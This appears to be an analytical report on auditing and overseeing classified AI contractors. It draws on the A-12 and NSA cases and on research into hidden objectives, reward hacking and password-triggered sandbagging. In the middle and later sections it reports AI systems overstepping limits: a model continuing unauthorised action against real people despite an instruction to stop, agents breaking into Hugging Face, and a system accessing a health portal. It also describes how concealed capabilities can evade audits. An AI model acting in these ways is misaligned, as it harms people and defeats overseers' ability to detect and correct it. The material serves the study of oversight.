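|---|---|
| 28 March | A briefer tells Cheney that costs could go a few hundred million dollars over the ceiling |
| 4 April | Christle's $1 billion estimate reaches Betti |
| 5 April | Cheney hears the $1 billion figure in a briefing, as one of the programme's risks and without special emphasis |
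| 17 April | Betti tells Cheney in a memo that the A-12 has a cost or schedule risk, but leaves out Christle's estimate |

Betti had telephoned the two companies on 13 April. McDonnell Douglas expected to stay within the ceiling. The head of General Dynamics later told investigators he had thought the work might overrun by $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb. According to Abba, he told Betti this at the time, but according to the Inspector General's account, he told Betti that the work would stay within the ceiling.

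On 26 April, Cheney told Congress that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development costs would stay within the ceiling, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*. By early May, the contractors had admitted to Elberfeld that they would probably exceed the ceiling. He recommended a candid briefing for the Navy's acquisition chief. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, had him cut his points to a short paper and then told him not to bring it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. On 31 May, the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would slip, they could not absorb the overrun, and the aircraft would miss some of its specifications. Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991.

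The Navy's inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, reported in November 1990. Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had operated them properly. He found that the contractors should have reported the likely overrun that spring, and that Elberfeld's projections were "unreasonably optimistic". Two admirals above Elberfeld had failed to supervise the contract or pass on what they knew. But Beach accepted Elberfeld's claim that he had repeatedly warned his superiors of major challenges.

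Beach thought Betti had acted properly. The Inspector General disagreed, finding that he had accepted general assurances without making the Navy or the companies show where Christle was wrong. She conceded that nobody could have settled the matter by 5 April, but Betti had three more weeks before Cheney's testimony. She found no evidence that anyone in the Secretary's office had intentionally suppressed the estimate. Abba considered Betti the best holder of the post he had known, and still thinks his subordinates did all they could and any failure was Betti's own. The Inspector General's view is more convincing, because the comptroller's draft had given Betti a similar warning six months earlier.

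The case only partly fits Aghion and Tirole's theory. Before March 1990 the Pentagon's cost analysts had very little chance of being informed, and the programme manager and contractors made the decisions in practice. But they kept control even after Christle's discovery. In the theory, the person who learns the truth also has the authority to decide, so they gain control immediately. In the Pentagon, Christle learned the truth but Betti had the authority, and Betti saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on this programme. Betti was also not the suspicious listener that Grossman and Milgrom assumed, because he asked for reassurance and got it.

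It supports Holmström and Milgrom more directly. The contractors relied on progress payments, which would fall if anyone officially forecast an overrun. Beach saw this as an incentive to be optimistic, and found that the companies, with the Navy's approval, had created the illusion of passing milestones when they had only postponed critical work. The resident auditors at both plants had not done required checks of the payment requests. When the Defense Contract Audit Agency looked again in September 1990, it found $227 million in overpayments.

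The A-12's secrets were mostly about money, and Christle could read them in a day or two because he could compare them with decades of similar programmes. An overseer suddenly given access to an AI contractor's records would have much less to compare them with. Even for the aircraft, nobody could say how much the remaining work would cost. In December 1990 the Navy estimated that development, including government costs, would cost $8.4 billion, while the Pentagon's independent cost group estimated $10.6 billion.

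### The NSA's telephone records

Somebody in the A-12 programme always knew what was happening, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran a secret system that apparently nobody understood as a whole.

From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect Americans' call records in bulk. The main condition was that the agency could search the records using a telephone number or other identifier only if it had a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the identifier was linked to a terrorist organisation. But the NSA also kept an "alert list" of identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its software compared each day's incoming records with the whole list.

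On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list (about 11%) had met the court's standard. The other 15,900 did not each lead to a full search, because the agency required approval before analysts could use the records to investigate a match further. The automatic comparison was still a breach, and it had gone on since the earliest days of the programme.

Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009, and the government notified the court six days later. On 28 January, the court demanded further explanation, including the name and title of every official who had known that the list contained unreviewed identifiers and the date each had learned it.

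Judge Reggie Walton ruled on 2 March that the daily comparisons had violated the court's orders. The comparisons also contradicted the sworn statements of several executive branch officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*, a summary of the case. The court had repeatedly renewed its permission based on inaccurate descriptions.

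The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, offered an explanation in a sworn declaration that February. He said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system's architecture, and that the staff who reviewed the agency's reports to the court had interpreted the terms in them differently. An engineer who knew exactly how the software matched numbers might not have known what the lawyers had promised, and the lawyers might not have known that the matching took place before anyone checked for approval.

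This asymmetry differs from the one in Aghion and Tirole's model, where at least one party may learn everything. The alert list also broke their assumption that nothing goes ahead if neither party is informed. That assumption is sensible for a project that needs a decision to start, but the list was already running, and it continued every day until somebody decided to stop it. An AI model already deployed on a classified network would also keep running until somebody stopped it. The surveillance court relied on written reports, so it had little chance of spotting the fault, and for more than two years nobody else had much chance either.

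### Whether the gap implies bad faith

This analysis need not treat engineers as suspects, though they could reasonably object that it does. The 81% figure depends entirely on who is informed, and would be the same if the engineer were completely honest. In the NSA case, the court received false descriptions, but there was no proof that anyone had set out to deceive it. The case does not establish good faith either. A confused organisation can also choose a convenient reading of the rules, and Walton was unconvinced by the agency's claim that it had read the restriction as covering only archived records.

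Managers may also stop the people who know most from reporting what they know. D'Angelo was an analyst rather than an engineer, but a lead engineer could easily be in her position. She calculated the overruns, warned Elberfeld, complained to her supervisor and then had to sit through a visit from the comptroller's office without discussing her figures. Anyone who judged her by what she told Hafer would have thought she was part of the problem. Elberfeld, whom Beach blamed for his optimism, later wanted to brief the acquisition chief but kept quiet because an admiral wanted him to.

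According to congressional investigators cited by IMA, both D'Angelo and Hafer received lower performance ratings afterwards. Hafer's superiors moved him to missile programmes, and D'Angelo left the department to work in public health. Cases like these would not encourage other engineers to bypass their managers and blow the whistle.

Some people hide things for gain, and auditors referred the A-12 payment requests to criminal investigators. But an overseer who assumes guilt will look for a culprit. In the NSA case, that overseer would have spent months looking for someone who had understood the whole system. Dividing authority among several engineers, so that none can change a system alone, is a sensible precaution against dishonesty. But it can leave each engineer knowing only one part, unless somebody is responsible for understanding how the parts fit together.

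## What an auditor can learn about an AI system

An auditor with access to a classified AI system can learn a good deal about it, though less than an accountant can learn from a company's books. How much the auditor learns depends mainly on what the contractor provides. In published experiments, auditors with good access often missed faults that researchers had planted, and in one experiment they also wrongly flagged every sound model.

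### Why a model is not an account book

An auditor has to test an AI model on examples and generalise from the results. An accountant can trace a payment in a ledger to its invoice and check both against a written rule, but a model contains no such rules. Engineers write the training program, which sets the model's weights, and nobody can tell by reading those billions of numbers whether the model will recognise a lorry in fog.

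Suppose an image-recognition model labels 300 test images without a mistake. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would get 300 images right in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If analysts run 20,000 images a day through it, that could mean 200 mistakes a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 test images without a mistake. Both calculations hold only if the test images are a random sample of the images the model will process in service. A test that used only clear-weather images, for example, would not show how often the model makes mistakes in fog.

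Rare triggers are even harder for an auditor to find. Researchers can train a model to change its behaviour when a password appears in its input. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

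*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI with finance and health care, where auditors have established methods, measures and expertise. AI developers often work on several projects at once and treat documenting their training data as slow and optional. An auditor with full rights of access may therefore ask for a record that nobody made. The chapter is mainly about civilian regulation, and a company used to defence paperwork may keep better records, though probably not for a commercial model it trained before the agreement began.

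### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the model is wrong on the auditor's own examples | Behaviour in situations nobody tried, and the cause of any error |
| Usage logs | What people ask of the model, and which tools it uses | Whether its answers were right, unless someone recorded the truth |
| Model weights | Some of what happens inside the model, and how it performs after extra training | What most of the numbers mean |
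| Training data and code | Whether test images were in the training set, and which terrain is scarce | How the finished model behaves |
| Interviews with staff | Informal trials, deferred repairs and worries that no document mentions | Whatever staff have forgotten, never knew or prefer to keep quiet |

An outside regulator usually starts with only the system's outputs and needs the developer's cooperation to get further, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). An organisation that runs someone else's model typically has the logs and the standing instructions, but not the weights or the training data. Many programme offices are probably in this position, and an auditor who relies on such an office for documents can't get any that the office never received.

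Even access to outputs varies in quality. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safety filters on a released product can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits can leave evaluators with too few results. At 100 queries a day, the 3,000 images above would take a month.

Detailed logs can correct a false impression given by an AI system's outputs. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people during a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) draws on the model's full written reasoning and on simulated reruns of the episode. It reports that the model often claimed the people were simulated, on grounds that did not support the claim.

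The researchers then added evidence that the people were real. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered correctly that continuing would harm real people, which would have reassured an auditor who only questioned it. But when they let it resume the task, it continued in every run they observed, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs after they added an explicit instruction to stop.

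Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish the cause. They suspected that the model's safety training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Testing this would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, which they lacked despite having an unusually full record and the company's cooperation.

An auditor can find exact copies of test images in the training data in an afternoon, but finding cropped or recoloured copies takes more skill. One person spending five seconds on each image, 40 hours a week, would need more than six years to look through 10 million images. This is one reason to interview staff early, since an engineer can often say which 2,000 images are worth looking at.

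The usual names for these levels of access can mislead. Writers on AI call access to outputs alone "black-box" and full access "white-box", but use "grey-box" inconsistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it to mean access to logs and instructions without the model's internals, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses it to mean limited access to those internals. A contractor could therefore provide the "grey-box access" it promised and still withhold what the auditor needed, so an agreement should list what the auditor will receive.

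### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well auditors do only if they know what is wrong with a model, so they plant a fault and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues prepared a model that engaged in reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training in ways its trainers did not intend. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

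One technique from that experiment makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

The three-out-of-four result is encouraging, but the game included no innocent models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, by AISI and its partners, that did include them. It dealt with sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a system has abilities beyond its specification.

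One team prepared five models for a second team to audit. Two were sandbaggers, which scored badly on certain tests unless a password appeared, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team, three or four people with 160 person-hours, could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers.

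The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct, and labelling every model a sandbagger would also have scored two.

Training the models was still the most useful method. A single worked example of a correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training even if they have not detected sandbagging. An overseer who wants to know the most a model can do could do the same, but would need permission to alter a copy of it.

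The contest may have been harder than most real audits because the first team tried to fool the second, as a dishonest contractor might. Accidental faults could be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues also point out that one team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round, are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

Automated auditors allow larger samples. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving in to users who are wrong. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

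| What the automated auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that prompts the target to imitate users | 53.2% |
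| Chat, plus a helper model that writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

If each yearly audit has a 35.5% chance of finding the fault, the delay formula gives an average of about 28 months before anyone finds it. With a 58% chance, the average falls to about 15 months.

Access to the model's internals helped less than one might expect. Tools that use it beat ordinary chat on some of the easier models, but none worked nearly as well as the helper models. The honesty tool made audits worse because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, which the auditor then pursued. Another tool correctly pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheats on impossible coding problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. So giving auditors the weights does little good unless they can form the right hypothesis from the clues they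 find.

How the researchers had trained a model made an even larger difference. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confession. The hardest models to audit had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confession. For these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how the contractor trained a model can't know which of these rates to expect.

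Different methods were also better at finding different faults. With ordinary chat, the auditor found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and excessive deference to users in 17. With the Petri reports, it found the animal welfare fault in 37 and the deference fault in 41. If the two methods miss faults independently, using both would find the animal welfare fault about 97% of the time and the deference fault about 74% of the time. This supports changing methods between audits, even if one method has a better average.

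These rates could be too high or too low for a classified system. The agent knew that each model had a hidden fault and was allowed ten guesses, and the researchers think that faults planted so narrowly may be easier to find than faults that develop on their own. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better one might well find more. Every model had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

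*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that when existing automated auditors have to play a malicious user, they either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, which makes the system under test look safer than it is. A commercial model that declines to discuss weapons, for example, would be a poor auditor of a targeting aid.

### Four levels of assurance

An official who reads that a system "passed an audit" needs to know how hard the auditors looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. Each level describes how much confidence readers can place in the auditors' conclusion, whether favourable or unfavourable.

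| Level | Duration | Access | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also some internals, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | Faults in whatever the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
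| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the weights, all training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

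Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all such companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They guessed that the upper two levels could be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in demand for them, though they are frank about how little the lower levels can prove.

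For a defence buyer, the jump from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is probably the most important, because auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume the company is not deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit would do little to reassure a programme office that suspects a contractor of hiding a failed test, since the contractor might keep the test out of the sample.

An AAL-1 audit would have cost 15% to 30% of what the Defense Department initially committed to each of its 2025 AI agreements, but no more than 0.3% of each agreement's maximum value. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as defence. The money would be easier to find then than after a programme has started.

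### Private auditors and security clearances

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and can't easily match the pace of new models. But they don't trust a purely private system either, and cite Enron as a warning of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent work. Brundage and colleagues also think this division would stop any one institution from controlling all oversight of AI.

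The paper mentions only briefly that AAL-4 may require clearances. Its argument about expertise also applies well to classified work. The Defense Department cannot fully identify its own AI staff, so it needs outside specialists, and private auditors can hold clearances just as contractors' engineers do.

The argument about public supervision applies poorly to classified programmes. When a company sells to the public, the government can act as a neutral party between the company and its customers. In a classified programme the government is the customer, and its officials decide who gets access. An office that disliked an audit firm's last report could exclude the firm without revoking its accreditation, by deciding that it no longer had a need to know. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will seek out friendly auditors. In a classified programme the government could do this itself,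 since both it and the company may want the programme to survive.

Financial independence would also be hard to preserve. Auditing rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited eight classified programmes of equal size would get 12.5% of its fees from each, which looks tolerable. If all eight belonged to the Defense Department, the firm would get all its fees from one client. Secrecy would also give the firm less reason to worry about its reputation.

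Private auditors are therefore a sound choice for the technical work, provided that whoever supervises them is independent of the department buying the system. GAO would be independent enough, but an agency head can refuse to give it the files.

### What secrecy adds

The experiments took place outside classified networks, so we can only infer how well their methods would work inside one. The first difficulty is finding auditors, who would need to understand AI, hold a clearance, have a place on the access list and have no stake in the contractor. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that develop it. Together, these requirements can quickly shrink even a large pool. As an invented example, if 400 people had the technical skill, 10% of them held a suitable clearance and half of those had no conflict of interest, 20 would be left to cover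 all the country's classified programmes.

Tools are harder to bring in than people. The automated auditor in the AuditBench experiment was a commercial model, and the most successful tools relied on a second model to write prompts. An auditor could not reach either model from a network without outside connections. Somebody would have to get both approved, install them and find computing power, then repeat much of this when better versions came out. Until then, an auditor would have only something like ordinary chat, the option that scored 35.5%. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 cover several AI companies, so a partial solution may be to use one company's model on the network to audit another's.

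The auditors' tests would also be exposed. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the audited company from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time. But on a classified network, the contractor's engineers may maintain the logs. OpenMined's PySyft software, run on secure hardware, can hide each side's secrets from the other, but its trials with Anthropic and AISI have used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

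Secrecy also makes an auditor's mistakes harder to correct. Taylor and colleagues published their models and some of their transcripts, so a sceptic can repeat the work. Nobody outside the programme could do that with a classified audit. If the auditors wrongly concluded that a model was sandbagging, as the British team did three times, the contractor could object but could not ask outside researchers to check. Auditors elsewhere would not learn that the method had failed and might keep using it.

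In the inquiry into Mythos 5, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the original transcripts, a larger group read redacted ones, and AISI arranged access for METR to conduct a separate review. As a similar compromise, a classified programme could have a second cleared team repeat part of the audit, but that team would come from the same small pool of cleared people.

Finally, the auditors may have examined a different system from the one in use. The same weights can behave differently with new instructions, a looser filter or an extra tool, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Companies also make special versions for particular customers, including government agencies, so a good audit of a commercial model may not apply to the classified version. Even an honest contractor might give auditors its newest version in a test facility while the closed network,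 where every update needs approval, still runs the one from six months earlier. Only cleared users could notice the difference, and they may never have seen the audit report.

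## Who watches the contractor between audits

A classified AI programme that misses its audit still has people looking at it, and some of them do not work for the contractor. The claim that an audit lapse leaves a programme effectively unmonitored rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders see the work only when they audit it.
2. Between audits, they rely on the contractor's reports.
3. People with an interest in the programme filter those reports.
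4. Nobody else fills the gap.

The claim depends most on the last premise, because even a poor source of information between audits makes a large difference. Suppose a yearly audit has a 50% chance of finding a given fault, and other sources, such as users' complaints, have a small but steady chance of exposing it each month:

| Monthly chance that another source exposes the fault | Mean delay with yearly audits | Mean delay with no audits |
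|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | Nobody ever finds it |
| 1% | 15 months | 100 months |
| 5% | 10 months | 20 months |

If a fault has a 5% chance of being exposed each month and there are no audits, it lasts 20 months on average, just slightly longer than a fault that only a yearly auditor can find. An audit lapse therefore leaves a programme unmonitored only for faults that nobody else is likely to expose.

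### The programme office

The programme office deals with the contractor all year and can see much that an annual auditor would miss, though it is not an external overseer. The official notice of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which HigherGov reproduces, places most of the work in the Washington area, so officials could easily visit.

Such officials notice faults but do not always document them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to assess disaster damage from aerial pictures. FEMA staff found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another year. An auditor who later relied on the files would have missed a fault the office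 already knew about.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at the Defense Department, and read 44 contracts and agreements. The sample is too small and too varied to give a rate for classified programmes. But officials at every agency GAO spoke to said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials at the agency that protects civilian networks relied on such experts to oversee the vendor after the award, and faced delays because the experts were not always available.

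An office also needs enforceable contract terms. For a second FEMA system, which drafts disaster plans, officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. They then found they couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. Maven officials likewise told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to weekly deliveries, though they have added more to later contracts.

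The Defense Department has been slow to find out whether it has enough people for this work. In 2024 it told GAO that it would label its AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the related changes by March 2027, but said it needed more money. A year later it had sent no further information, and GAO listed none of its three AI workforce recommendations as fully implemented.

Even a well-staffed office may lack the right records. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get the data to monitor systems that companies treat as proprietary. Khlaaf, the AI safety engineer, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescales of the four 2025 agreements.

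The programme office may also choose to overlook problems. The manager of the A-12 aircraft programme had warnings from his own analyst but reported a lower figure. Auditors are therefore not the only people who see the work, but there is limited reassurance that the office will report or act on what it sees.

### What the released contracts require

The Pentagon's agreements with the AI companies require them to tell it a great deal. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover the four AI agreements of 2025 and later amendments. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contract language it quotes comes from the government's release.

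| Provision | What the government learns | What it might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings on model performance | How well the company's best models do, with examples of their use | How often the delivered version makes mistakes in service |
| Risk forecasts | Dangers the company expects from future models | Faults in the present one |
| Tabletop exercises (simulated crises) | How officials and engineers might use the system | What users actually asked it last month |
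| Engineers embedded with military units (OpenAI, February 2026) | Daily advice from people who know the system | Anything the engineers' employer tells them to keep quiet |
| "System Oversight" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Unknown, because the government redacted the whole section | Unknown |

The Intercept describes no clause that lets officials inspect a company's training data or internal test records. One may be redacted, as are several things the Pentagon added to its order. The outlet found no oversight section in the documents for Google or xAI. That is weak evidence that those companies have none, because the government had so far released classified-network paperwork only for OpenAI.

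Most of these provisions let the company decide what to include. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products. She also thinks their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on speculative dangers that suit the companies.

Filtered reports are still worth reading, mainly for bad news. Suppose 20% of models have a serious fault, and that a contractor sends a favourable report on 95% of sound models and 70% of faulty ones. A favourable report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to only about 16%, but an unfavourable one raises it to 60%.

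Raw figures are harder to filter than briefings. The Pentagon's cost analysts found the A-12 overrun in the contractors' monthly reports, because the companies had to supply the figures in a standard form. The AI equivalent might be a monthly file of user-reported errors, broken down by weather and terrain. A programme office could require one without a new law.

The Defense Department has already written standard terms of roughly this kind for another purpose. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes language-model guidance that implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Contractors may have to supply documentation on the model and a way for users to report bad outputs, and must answer a written notice of an apparent violation within 15 business days. Officials can also ask about training and evaluation. The guidance covers factual accuracy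 as well as political neutrality, so it could expose some ordinary mistakes. But officials can tailor the terms to each purchase, and the guidance does not cover systems other than language models, such as one that only recognises vehicles.

The government also shares information with the contractor, which can weaken the government's own checks. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies may receive datasets for measuring how well a model does the department's work. A company with the test questions could train on them, on purpose or by accident. According to GAO, the White House budget office tells civilian agencies that a vendor should not have access to the data the agencies use for independent evaluation. The Pentagon may withhold a separate set of tests, in which case sharing the datasets would do no harm.

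Outsiders cannot be sure which text the parties signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a released document in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The records request had covered only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*.

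The company and the department may well be right, since drafts are sometimes misfiled. But a separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an amendment with the same number on 6 February, and neither has published the full text, which would settle the question. An auditor would need the signed version before checking anything else.

### What OpenAI noticed about its own systems

A contractor's own staff can watch a system every day, and they know it better than anyone else. OpenAI's incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well internal monitoring works at a leading company. They did not involve classified programmes, so they provide little direct evidence about the company's secret work.

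In June, an OpenAI system accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company noticed in August, one to three months later, and told Australia in September. A quarterly audit that caught every problem would have found this one after six weeks on average, so the company, despite continuous access to its own records, may have been no faster than an auditor who visited once a quarter.

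A break-in the following month came to light faster, but the victim disclosed it first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills, according to the technical report it published in August. OpenAI was running the test and had good reason to watch it closely. METR, which investigated separately, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

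Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into other companies' networks during tests, so the weakness is not unique to OpenAI. But disclosed incidents are a biased sample. A company that stops a misbehaving agent within five minutes may have nothing to announce, and outsiders don't know how often that happens.

A classified network might do better in some respects. It has no ordinary connection to the internet, so an agent on it would find it much harder to reach a foreign health portal. Administrators can also tie each action to a named user. But fewer potential victims of a fault there could complain publicly. If an agent read files on another office's server, the person who noticed might not know that a contractor's model was involved, or might not be allowed to ask.

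Companies seem to accept that their own monitoring isn't enough. OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it backed annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices the next month, and OpenAI called the suit unfair.

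### What AI companies can see on classified networks

A company can only monitor a deployed model if it can see what the model is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have given very different accounts of their position on the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a great deal of access. The company supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests or answers. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses the models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. Cleared engineers help the users, and cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop". OpenAI could end the agreement if the government broke the terms.

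This would provide monitoring between audits, but mainly of forbidden uses. A classifier that looks for surveillance requests would not be designed to catch the model wrongly reporting that a bridge can carry a tank. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of its staff can read the classified conversations, or whether they must report problems to anyone in government. A small team with security clearance could find a breach but be unable to describe it to the company's directors.

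The two parties may also disagree about what counts as a breach. The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits that refer to existing law and policy, and OpenAI strengthened the language on surveillance two days after announcing the deal. Rozenshtein, a law professor, told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might understand its contract differently from the department. In that case, OpenAI's classifiers could flag something the department considers permitted, and nobody else could follow the dispute.

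In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified military networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). This statement concerns control more than visibility. The Pentagon had claimed that the company kept enough control over its technology to be a danger, and had labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems.

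The court filing does not establish what Anthropic can see, because a company could receive a model's logs even if it could not change the model. But The Intercept reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Cleared colleagues may have known when he did not, but more likely the company had no way to find out.

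All three parties had a reason to describe the arrangements as they did. OpenAI stressed how much it could check because it was answering critics who thought it had given up its limits. Anthropic was contesting the sabotage label, which the Pentagon was defending, so it emphasised how little it could do. The three accounts can all still be partly true, because the models reached the networks by different routes. OpenAI runs its own safety software in the cloud, whereas Claude first arrived inside another company's product.

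The courts have not resolved the question either. A federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026, according to The Intercept. In a parallel case, a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. It is safest to assume that what a company can see depends on how it supplies the model, so an overseer should ask about each deployment separately.

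### Fire alarms in a closed building

Congress never relied on audits alone to supervise the executive. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative to find or deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Legislators then step in when somebody complains.

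McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to running routine audits ("police patrols"). Audits waste time on offices that have done nothing wrong and cover only a sample of the rest, while complaints direct attention to cases that somebody cares about. If they are right, counting missed audits understates how much oversight there is, because an agency that nobody has audited for five years may still have 10,000 people ready to complain about it.

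Fire-alarm oversight depends on outsiders being able to notice problems. A farmer knows when a subsidy cheque is late, but a family whose house a model has wrongly marked as a weapons store will probably never learn that a model was involved. Rival companies can complain about how the department awarded a contract, though they can't test the winner's classified system.

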